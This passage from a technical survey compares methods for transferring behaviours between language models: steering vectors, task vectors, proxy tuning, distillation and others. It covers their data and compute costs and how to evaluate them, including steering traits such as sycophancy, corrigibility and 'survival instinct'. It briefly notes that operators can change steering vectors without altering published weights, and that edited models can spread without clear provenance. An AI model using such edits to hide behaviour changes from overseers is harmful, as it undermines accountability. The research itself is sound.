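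Perin and colleagues made a direct comparison. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B to show all three traits and added together three changes meant to suppress them, so lower trait scores are better.

| Combined changes | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 77.1 |
| Steering vectors | 17.1 | 56.2 | 28.3 | 55.0 |
| Steer2Edit | 0.5 | 12.5 | 2.1 | 32.3 |
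| Training-free task vectors | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 79.2 |
| Ordinary task vectors | 0.3 | 44.7 | 6.2 | 32.9 |

The training-free edits combine best here, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The team chose each method's strength for amplifying a trait and then reversed the sign, so no method was tuned for suppression. The traits also overlap. In Llama, the hallucination edit alone reduced the evil score from 95.4 to 26.2, and in Qwen it nearly eliminated evil and cut sycophancy from 64.7 to 6.6. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well edits for unrelated behaviours combine, and the three styles tested by Kunda and colleagues are a better guide. In Qwen, combining all three edits also lowered the GSM8K score from 78.5 to 69.6 per cent.

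### Who can inspect the change

A steering vector is part of the software that runs the model, so a company can add, change or remove one without altering the weights it has published. Ostermann and colleagues warn that this makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a model's behaviour. Users see only the answers, but with proxy tuning the operator can at least compare the scores before and after the offset and see exactly which tokens it changed.

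A weight edit leaves a permanent record, which anyone with the original weights can recover by subtracting them from the edited weights. For a training-free task vector, the difference in each edited matrix has rank one, and its output direction is the steering vector, up to sign and scale. The edit is much harder to find without the original weights. Sun and colleagues warn that people may redistribute edited models without making clear where they came from.

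## How much labelled data and compute does each method need?

Most transfer methods reuse something that took a lot of data or compute to produce, such as a post-trained model, so their requirements depend on whether that earlier work counts. The table lists the earlier work separately from the data for the transfer itself, the data for choosing settings and the compute used at run time.

| Method | Already spent on the source | Data for the transfer | Data for choosing settings | Cost per generated token |
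|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vectors | Fine-tuning, usually on labelled data | None if the models match, otherwise calibration examples | Held-out examples, to pick the strength | Unchanged |
| Distillation (MiniLLM) | Fine-tuning the teacher on human-written answers | The same answers for the student's first training, then prompts and general text | 1,000 prompts with reference answers | Unchanged |
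| Proxy tuning | Tuning the small model | None | None | Two more models run |
| Steering vectors | Nothing beyond the model | 290 to 1,000 questions with marked answers | 50 questions with marked answers | Almost unchanged |
| Patchscopes | Nothing beyond the model | None within a model, 10,000 unlabelled texts between models | Known answers, to pick layers | Unchanged, after an extra run for each patch |
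| Activation intervention | A steering vector or adapter, usually from labelled data | Unlabelled texts for the alignment map | Usually marked examples | Almost unchanged |
| UNLOCK | Nothing for step-by-step reasoning, post-training for mathematics | 4 to 1,024 unlabelled questions | Development questions, probably with known answers | Almost unchanged, but answers get longer |

### Where the count of labelled data starts

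Balasubramanian and colleagues mark task vectors and proxy tuning as needing no labelled data, which is correct for anyone who can download a model that has already been fine-tuned. Liu and colleagues needed no data of their own to steer Llama 2 70B because they used a chat model that Meta had already published. Meta had trained that chat model on worked examples and human feedback.

Where no tuned model existed, "Tuning Language Models by Proxy" trained one, using 7,473 worked solutions for GSM8K and 87,622 questions with answers for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Tuning the 70B model directly would have taken the same labels, so proxy tuning saved only compute. Most task vectors also need labelled data, to train the tuned model they are computed from.

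Distillation gets a "no" because the count includes the labelled data used to prepare the models. Gu and colleagues used human-written answers to prepare the teacher and student, but the distillation stage uses only the prompts from that dataset. The teacher can also be any model that already handles such tasks well, and its answers could replace the human ones in the student's first round of training. A developer with a good chat model and a collection of unlabelled prompts can therefore distil without labels. If proxy tuning gets a "yes" because a tuned model already exists, distillation from an existing teacher should get a "yes" too.

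The "no" for steering vectors fits the recipe that Panickssery and colleagues used, but the labels can need little human work. Five of the seven question sets came from existing Anthropic collections. GPT-4 wrote the other two, for hallucination and refusal, including the 1,408 questions used to compute those two vectors.

UNLOCK compares two prompts or two models, so individual answers don't need labels. Someone still has to know which prompt or model shows the behaviour, but that is one label for the whole set. Ordinary steering could also use unlabelled questions, by running them once with a system prompt that asks for the behaviour and once with one that forbids it, then averaging the differences. Panickssery and colleagues wrote such pairs of system prompts, including "You always refuse user requests", but used them only to compare prompting with steering.

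The "no" for Patchscopes is the hardest to defend. Ghandeharioun and colleagues say the method needs no training data unless it uses a map between layers or models, and those maps need no labels. The closest thing to labelled data is the handful of examples in some target prompts. Known answers also matter when choosing a layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues avoided that choice by accepting a correct answer from any target layer, but anyone using the method on new questions would probably test the candidate layers on questions with known answers.

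Activation intervention needs labelled data only for the steering vector or adapter, not for the alignment map, so making the vector from two contrasting prompts would remove the need for labels.

### Labels for choosing the settings

UNLOCK is marked "yes" because it computes both the direction and the map without labels. But Balasubramanian and colleagues choose its four settings by searching on development questions, and they don't say which score they use to compare the options. Since they judge the method by accuracy and keep the best-performing settings, the search almost certainly requires known answers.

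The number of answers can be small. Some of the mathematics experiments used the same 32 questions per test for the direction, the map and the settings, but the paper's analysis suggests that an accurate direction takes at least 64. A few of the solved questions could also go in the prompt as worked examples, which the mathematics experiments did not test.

In the experiments based on the MATH collection, the settings were checked on two further collections and applied unchanged to all four tests. This is closer to label-free use, because a new mathematics test requires no new answers. The step-by-step experiments are further from it, because their best settings differed from test to test.

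Other methods also need labels at this stage. Panickssery and colleagues compared layers on 50 labelled questions per behaviour, and Gu and colleagues chose MiniLLM's training settings by measuring the word overlap between its outputs and human reference answers. Ilharco and colleagues tuned the strength of their task vectors on held-out examples, although adding a task vector at full strength removes the need for this tuning.

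Proxy tuning comes closest to needing no labelled data. With a published pair of small models and the strength left at 1, it needs no labels for the transfer or for choosing settings. UNLOCK comes closer only if the source model's training is also counted, because its step-by-step direction comes from a base model and two prompts.

### One-off costs

Producing a steering vector takes little compute. Panickssery and colleagues computed one in about five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same 7B model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two, or about four times as much processor time. Computing the vector requires only forward passes, in which the model processes text without computing or storing the gradients used in training.

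The five-minute figure doesn't appear to include the search for a layer. Computing a vector from 1,000 questions takes 2,000 forward passes, because each question has two answers. Testing 32 layers with two multipliers on 50 questions takes 3,200, more than computing the vector. The statistic that Hundia and colleagues propose removes much of this work. The fine-tuning figure also leaves out any search, because Panickssery and colleagues did not optimise the fine-tuning settings. For a 7B model, either method needs so little compute that writing good questions probably costs more.

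Searching for UNLOCK's best settings could take much more compute than calculating its direction. With 1,024 questions, calculating the direction and map takes about 3,000 forward passes, two in the source model and one in the target for each question. The winning settings for step-by-step reasoning use seven different numbers of questions, eight ranks, four strengths and two ways of combining the differences. Since the rank can't exceed the number of questions, a full grid of these values has 280 combinations. Testing each on 32 questions would require generating 8,960 answers of up to 512 tokens each.

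The main one-off work in proxy tuning is training the small model, if no suitable one exists. Liu and colleagues compared this with training LoRA adapters for the larger models, using four A100 GPUs throughout.

| Training run | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model, all weights | 2 h 35 min | 30 h 11 min |
| 13B model, LoRA adapter | 3 h 49 min | 33 h 55 min |
| 70B model, LoRA adapter | 39 h 20 min | 459 h 6 min |

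The small model trains about 15 times faster than the adapter for the 70B model, but only slightly faster than the adapter for the 13B model. Training it also takes less hardware than full fine-tuning of the largest model, which used 256 of Google's TPU chips.

The training hours are probably inflated. TriviaQA has 11.7 times as many training examples as GSM8K, and training the 7B and 70B models on it took almost exactly 11.7 times as long, even though trivia questions with short answers contain far less text than worked solutions. The most likely explanation is that the program padded every example to the same length, so much of the computing time went on blank tokens.

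Distillation takes more compute per training token than ordinary fine-tuning. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight to process a token and about six to train on it. MiniLLM samples each token from a blend of teacher and student, so both models must run. With a 13B teacher and a 7B student, generating a token takes about 40 billion operations and training on it takes another 42 billion, roughly twice the compute of fine-tuning the student alone. Gu and colleagues also mix in general text, which requires further compute.

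### The running cost of proxy tuning

A merged task vector adds no computation when the model generates a token, and a distilled student needs the same computation as any other model of its size. Steering Llama 2 7B at one layer adds 4,096 additions per token to the roughly 14 billion operations the model already performs. UNLOCK changes every layer and rescales the activations, but still adds far less than 1 per cent to the model's operations.

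Proxy tuning is the only method here that adds substantial compute per token, and the relative increase depends on the size of the target model. A 70B target with two 7B models uses 84 billion weights per token, 1.2 times as many as the 70B model alone. A 13B target with the same pair uses 27 billion, about 2.1 times as many as the 13B model alone. The "no" under "fixed compute" is correct for both targets but doesn't show this difference.

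Liu and colleagues measured larger slowdowns than these ratios predict. They ran the three models one after another, answering one request at a time, and compared the speed with that of a directly tuned model the same size as the target.

| Target | Ratio of weights | Ratio of layers | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 to 2.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 to 1.6 |

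The measurements lie between the two ratios. A plausible reason is that each layer takes some fixed time to start, whatever its size, and the two small models add 64 layers to the target's 40 or 80. For the 70B model, a 512-token answer took 88 seconds instead of 56.

Running the models in parallel removes most of the delay. In a pilot test, proxy tuning on three processors was about as fast as a directly tuned model on one. Proxy tuning still requires the extra computation, though, and it can't produce each token until the slowest of the three models has finished.

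Memory use also grows. At two bytes per weight, the 70B model takes 140 gigabytes and the small pair adds 28. For the 13B model, the pair raises the total from 26 gigabytes to 54, which still fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor.

The models also store intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token of the conversation to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Each 7B model stores about 0.52 megabytes per token, compared with about 0.33 for Llama 2 70B, because only the 70B model shares keys and values between attention heads. Adding two 7B models therefore raises this part of the memory to 4.2 times its original size, from about 1.3 to 5.5 gigabytes for a 4,000-token conversation. A server with many simultaneous users may run out of memory for conversations long before the extra weights become a problem.

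Running the small models only where they matter could save compute, since the offset changed the 13B model's most likely token at no more than a quarter of positions. Liu and colleagues observe that correcting only the first few tokens has limited success, because the base model tends to fall back into endless repetition. A better scheme would need to predict, with little compute, which later tokens need correcting.

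### Cost per token and cost per answer

The phrase "fixed compute" understates how much compute UNLOCK uses, because steering can make answers longer. In the sprint problem from the step-by-step experiments, the steered answer was about ten times as long as the unsteered one. Each token took almost the same compute as before, so the whole answer took about ten times as much. A step-by-step prompt also lengthens answers, and the model needs the extra text to reach the right answer, but a fair comparison of the compute needed to run each method should include it.

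A transfer can also reduce compute by shortening answers. When Liu and colleagues asked the Llama 2 13B base model for actors who had started on Broadway, it repeated one line until it reached the length limit, while the proxy-tuned model gave a list and stopped. Proxy tuning uses 2.1 times as much compute per token, so it reduces the total when the answer is less than about half as long. Vitenko's steering vector for shorter reasoning saves compute more directly, since it cut answer length by almost half with no extra models.

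### When direct training becomes cheaper

Proxy tuning costs less than direct training at the start and more with every token. To find the point where the totals are equal, let $N$ be the number of weights in the large model, $n$ the number in each small model, and $D$ the number of training tokens, counting repeated passes. Using the same rule of thumb, direct training costs $6(N-n)D$ more operations than training the small model, and proxy tuning costs $4n$ more for each token it processes. The totals are equal after

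$$T = \frac{6(N-n)D}{4n} = \frac{3(N-n)}{2n}\,D$$

tokens, including those in the prompts. For a 70B target and 7B small models, $T$ is 13.5 times $D$. For a 13B target, it is only 1.3 times $D$.

If a GSM8K training example averages 200 tokens, two passes through the 7,473 examples come to about 3 million tokens. Training the 70B model directly then takes less total compute than proxy tuning after about 40 million tokens of use. For the 13B model, the threshold is about 4 million. A service handling 10,000 problems a day, at 200 tokens each, would reach 40 million tokens in 20 days.

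Based on the times Liu and colleagues measured, the extra running time of proxy tuning would exceed the training time it saves even sooner, after about 3,300 answers, or 1.7 million tokens. On GSM8K, training the adapter for the 70B model took 147 more processor-hours than training the 7B model, but proxy tuning added about 32 seconds on five processors to each 512-token answer.

This is probably too early for a busy service, because processors are mostly idle when they answer one request at a time, and handling many requests together reduces the processor time per token. The padding in the training runs has the opposite effect, because it overstates the processor time that direct training needs. The formula avoids both distortions, so 40 million tokens is the better estimate for the 70B model.

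The length of the answers matters too. Training on TriviaQA took much longer and its answers are only a few words, so the 70B adapter uses less total compute only after about 2.3 million questions, based on the times measured for 8-token prompts and answers.

Proxy tuning has a larger advantage when the small tuned model already exists and training the large one takes a lot of compute. For example, post-training the 32B Olmo 3 Think model took nine days and about 221,000 processor-hours. Running a pair of 7B models alongside it would add 44 per cent to the compute needed to run the 32B model, if compute rises in proportion to the number of weights. The extra compute would equal that used for post-training once the large model had run for about 500,000 processor-hours, or 58 processors running for a year. A research group might never use that much, but a popular chat service would pass it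 quickly.

A student usually takes less compute to run than its teacher, so distillation can eventually save more compute than it uses. The 7B student saves about 12 billion operations per token compared with the 13B teacher. Training takes 82 billion operations per token, so distillation breaks even after about seven tokens of use for each token of training, or somewhat more with the general text included.

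These calculations assume that the methods perform equally well, but often they don't. On TriviaQA, LoRA adapters beat proxy tuning by 10.1 points on the 13B model and 12.6 on the 70B model, so direct training may be worthwhile well before the break-even point. On GSM8K, the 13B model scored 43.9 per cent with proxy tuning, 32.4 with an adapter and 51.0 with full fine-tuning, so beating proxy tuning there required full fine-tuning, which takes more compute than training an adapter.

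The count of tokens toward break-even also restarts whenever the large model changes. Liu and colleagues used the same 7B models to steer both the 13B and 70B targets, whereas direct training needs a separate run for each. A developer who replaces the large model every few months but can keep the same small pair may never generate enough tokens with any one version to justify training it.

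## How can one tell whether a transfer worked?

Researchers judge whether a transfer worked with two kinds of measure. Intrinsic measures use the model's activations or raw scores. They include how closely a translated activation matches the target's own, how far a vector shifts the difference between two logits, and how much probability the model gives to the letter of the intended answer. Extrinsic measures use the model's finished output, for example by checking whether its code passes a set of tests.

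Intrinsic measures take little compute and detect small changes, but they may have little to do with anything a user would notice. For example, Bello and colleagues fitted a linear map between the features that sparse autoencoders had found in Gemma 2 2B and those found in Gemma 2 9B. The map had a smaller error than one fitted between random matrices of the same size, which suggests that the two models store related features. It doesn't show that moving a vector from one model to the other will change the second model's answers.

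### When the letter changes but the answer does not

Suppose a model gives the intended answer a probability of 0.20 on each of 100 two-option questions, and a steering vector raises this to 0.45. The intended answer's logit minus the other option's logit rises from −1.39 to −0.20 on every question. But if the model always picks the more likely option, it gives the same 100 answers as before.

Something similar may have happened with the refusal vector of Panickssery and colleagues. Adding it made the refusing answer more likely on multiple-choice questions but left GPT-4's rating of free text unchanged. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer but raised the rating from 0.58 to 1.26. The probabilities come from the 13B model and the ratings from the 7B model, so this is only weak evidence that the two measures disagree.

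Raj tested this more directly in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. He used multiple-choice questions to choose the layer and strength for each behaviour, then had the models answer 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 4, with no information about which model had written them or how that model was steered.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
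|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy responded as intended in both directions. Hallucination rose whether Raj added or subtracted the vector, perhaps because any steering that strong makes the text less accurate. Some steered answers from Llama 3.1 8B also failed to end within 4,096 tokens, a problem that a test based on one-letter answers can't detect. Raj left out the 12 affected sets of answers, out of 288, so the averages omit some of the worst failures.

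### Are the crosses in the evaluation column fair?

The April 2026 table lists "no" under extrinsic evaluation for steering vectors, Patchscopes and activation intervention. Balasubramanian and colleagues don't define the column. The closest they come is a remark that earlier work on transferring steering vectors often relied on rough signs of success, whereas they count correct answers on standard reasoning tests.

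The crosses are defensible by that standard. Questions about corrigibility and survival instinct have no correct answers, and the steering study's main results are the probabilities of answer letters. The study used MMLU only to check whether steering harmed the model's general performance. The accuracy figures for Patchscopes mostly measure how well the method reads an activation, and even its two-step reasoning test did not give a model a lasting skill.

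Both the steering vector paper by Panickssery and colleagues and the Patchscopes paper went beyond intrinsic measures. Panickssery and colleagues had the models write open-ended answers and ran TruthfulQA, where subtracting the sycophancy vector improved the score slightly. For a behaviour such as refusal, checking whether the model refuses measures the real task directly. The Patchscopes paper reported the share of questions answered correctly.

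The column is also inconsistent. Distillation gets a "yes", although MiniLLM's main measures were word overlap with reference answers and ratings by GPT-4. Panickssery and colleagues used the same kind of rating for steering, so it should count there too if it counts for distillation.

The crosses are wrong if they are read as describing the methods themselves. A researcher can steer a model and count the problems it solves. Command-V did so with transferred adapters, and UNLOCK, which gets a "yes", is itself a form of activation intervention.

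### Testing what should stay the same

Tests of a transfer need to cover what it should leave unchanged as well as the intended behaviour. A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. A transfer can also disrupt unrelated abilities.

Panickssery and colleagues ran such a test with ten MMLU questions from each of 57 subjects. They reduced each question to two options and measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B assigned to the correct option, which was 0.63 without steering.

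| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Vector added |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Corrigibility | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Hallucination | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| "Survival instinct" | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Refusal | 0.64 | 0.59 |

They conclude that steering does not significantly affect performance. That is reasonable for adding the vectors, which leaves the average at 0.63, but subtracting them lowers six of the seven scores and the average to 0.60. Subtracting the hallucination vector, which a developer would normally want to do, lowers the score from 0.63 to 0.57. Guessing between two options would score 0.50, so this removes almost half of the model's advantage over guessing. The test is also intrinsic, so it can't show whether the model's written answers got worse.

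Passing one side-effect test doesn't guarantee passing another. Raj chose steering strengths that kept losses within three percentage points on MMLU and two other tests, one of science questions and one of everyday situations. At those strengths, accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.2 points, though the test used only 64 problems and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. Perplexity on Wikipedia text also rose by an average of 6.6 per cent, and stronger steering generally did more damage. GSM8K accuracy may have fallen more because the model has to write out a solution with the vector acting on every token, whereas the other three tests only compare given answers.

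### AxBench: steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with simpler ways of getting the same result. They used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. The model had to answer ordinary requests while bringing in the concept. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept ($c$), for relevance to the request ($r$) and for fluency ($f$), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

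$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

An answer with 2 points each for concept and fluency but 1 for relevance scores 1.5 overall. A 0 in any category makes the overall score 0, so an answer that only repeats the name of the bridge scores 0. For each concept, the team chose the steering strength on five requests and tested it on five others. The table shows scores averaged over two layers per model.

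| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (20 concepts) | 0.68 | – |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Steering vector trained by gradient descent (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Steering vector from a difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting and fine-tuning performed similarly on the smaller model, but prompting did much better on the larger one. The difference of averages, the calculation used in contrastive activation addition, did much worse than either.

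AxBench also shows that an intrinsic measure can be a poor guide to how well a method steers. The same difference of averages was the best method for detecting a concept. Given one text with the concept and one without, it scored the first higher about 94 per cent of the time. A direction can evidently be good for detecting a concept without being good for producing it.

The training data put the difference of averages at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contained the concept, while Gemma wrote those without it, in response to other requests, so the difference between the two sets also reflects writing style and subject matter. The sparse autoencoders may also have been capable of a higher score. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected features with labelled data and tuned the strength for each one, which brought the autoencoders' score close to that of LoRA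 in AxBench, but not to that of prompting.

For practical purposes, a prompt is a fair baseline for a chat model, because anyone who wants to control the model can use its training to follow instructions, though Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that this training makes the comparison unfair. Prompting would work less well in a base model, which is the usual target for transferring post-trained skills.

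### Where prompting still leads

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed the flaw in AxBench's training data by having one model write both texts in each pair in response to the same request. They compared 23 methods on the two Gemma models and measured side effects, including those on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. Any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused greater side effects overall.

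The table shows some of their results for the 2B model, on the same scale of 0 to 2 points. A-PSR is a learned steering method that acts at every layer and varies its strength from token to token.

| Method | Gain in concept score, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
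| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Even with cleaner training data, the difference of averages had a third of the prompt's effect and more than twice its loss of relevance. When the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the gain in concept score stayed the same but the loss of relevance more than doubled, so a test in English alone would have missed most of it. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using the English test requests themselves, which favours the adjustable methods over the prompt.

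The ranking depends on what one wants to control. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested topics, truthfulness, personality traits and emotions. Its method, CCS, starts from a difference of averages and removes directions along which other concepts vary more than the intended one. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, with AxBench scored from 0 to 2 and the rest from 0 to 100.

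| Test | No steering | Prompt | Difference of averages | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics (AxBench) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |
| Personality traits | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Emotions | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |

In all three models tested, prompting scored highest on topics and CCS scored highest on the other three tests. But the prompt was a single short instruction, such as to focus on incorporating the concept, while the team tuned the steering methods for each concept and reported results at the best-scoring strength. In Gemma, answers were less truthful and informative with the prompt than without it, so a better prompt might well have closed some of the gap.

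Steering may have an advantage over a system prompt in long conversations. In a test with Qwen3 8B and five topics, the share of replies that were both fluent and on topic fell over 20 turns from 91 to 71 per cent with a system prompt, and from 93 to 80 per cent with CCS steering. With steering based on a simple difference of averages, it fell from 36 to 10 per cent.

Prompting and steering can also work together. When Panickssery and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B a system prompt asking for a behaviour, adding the steering vector further raised the probability of the intended answer for five of the seven behaviours. For the other two, sycophancy and refusal, the prompt worked better without the vector.

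### No head-to-head test of the six methods

No published test seems to compare most of the six methods on the same models and tasks. Yang and colleagues cover only one of the six, steering vectors. Perin and colleagues compare steering vectors with ordinary task vectors but don't transfer either between models.

Comparing scores from separate papers is an unreliable way to tell whether a transfer worked. A different prompt and grader can change a result by more than many transfers do, as the conflicting MATH scores for one unmodified 1.5B model showed.

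### Controls for a sound test

Four comparisons show how much a transfer is worth:

- The untouched target must answer the same questions with the same grader and length limit. Otherwise a change in the test can look like a gain.
- A good prompt needs as much care as the transfer. Researchers should try several and choose among them on separate questions, as they do for steering strengths.
- Tuning the target directly shows how much improvement was available. The Cross-LoRA experiments left almost none to measure.
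- The source model should take the test too, since it sometimes beats the improved target, as with UNLOCK and proxy tuning.

Comparing a steering vector with random vectors of the same length shows whether its effect depends on its direction or whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Raj tried 20 random vectors for each of 109 steering settings. Their average effect on the intended behaviour was close to zero, while the real vectors raised answer probability by an average of 0.124. A model may react more strongly to some directions than to others, even when the vectors have the same length, so Raj also scaled random vectors until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. They still had almost no effect on the intended behaviour.

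Raj used each vector only in the model it came from. In a transfer between models, the random vector should pass through the same alignment map as the real one, as it did in VERS. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) includes another useful control, a vector computed for a different task. If that vector works equally well, the effect isn't specific to the task.

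Researchers should choose layers, strengths and other settings on separate data and then fix them. When Raj did this, the average behavioural gain was almost the same on new questions as on those used to choose the settings. Side effects were harder to predict. Every setting that failed under the one-point limit failed because of side effects, and only one of them also failed to change the behaviour clearly. Choosing settings for their small measured losses favours those that were lucky in the first test. Raj notes that his strict statistical criterion may also have failed some harmless settings.

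The last check is whether the gain comes only from answer format. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of problems but puts only half of its answers in a format the grader can read, so it scores 30 per cent. A transfer that teaches it only the format doubles the score. Balasubramanian and colleagues prompted every model to end with the same marked phrase, so that models trained to put answers in a box would have no advantage. This doesn't help a base model that doesn't follow the instruction. The problem would show up in a count of readable answers before and after the transfer, or in a test that gives the target model a few worked examples in the required format instead of the transfer.
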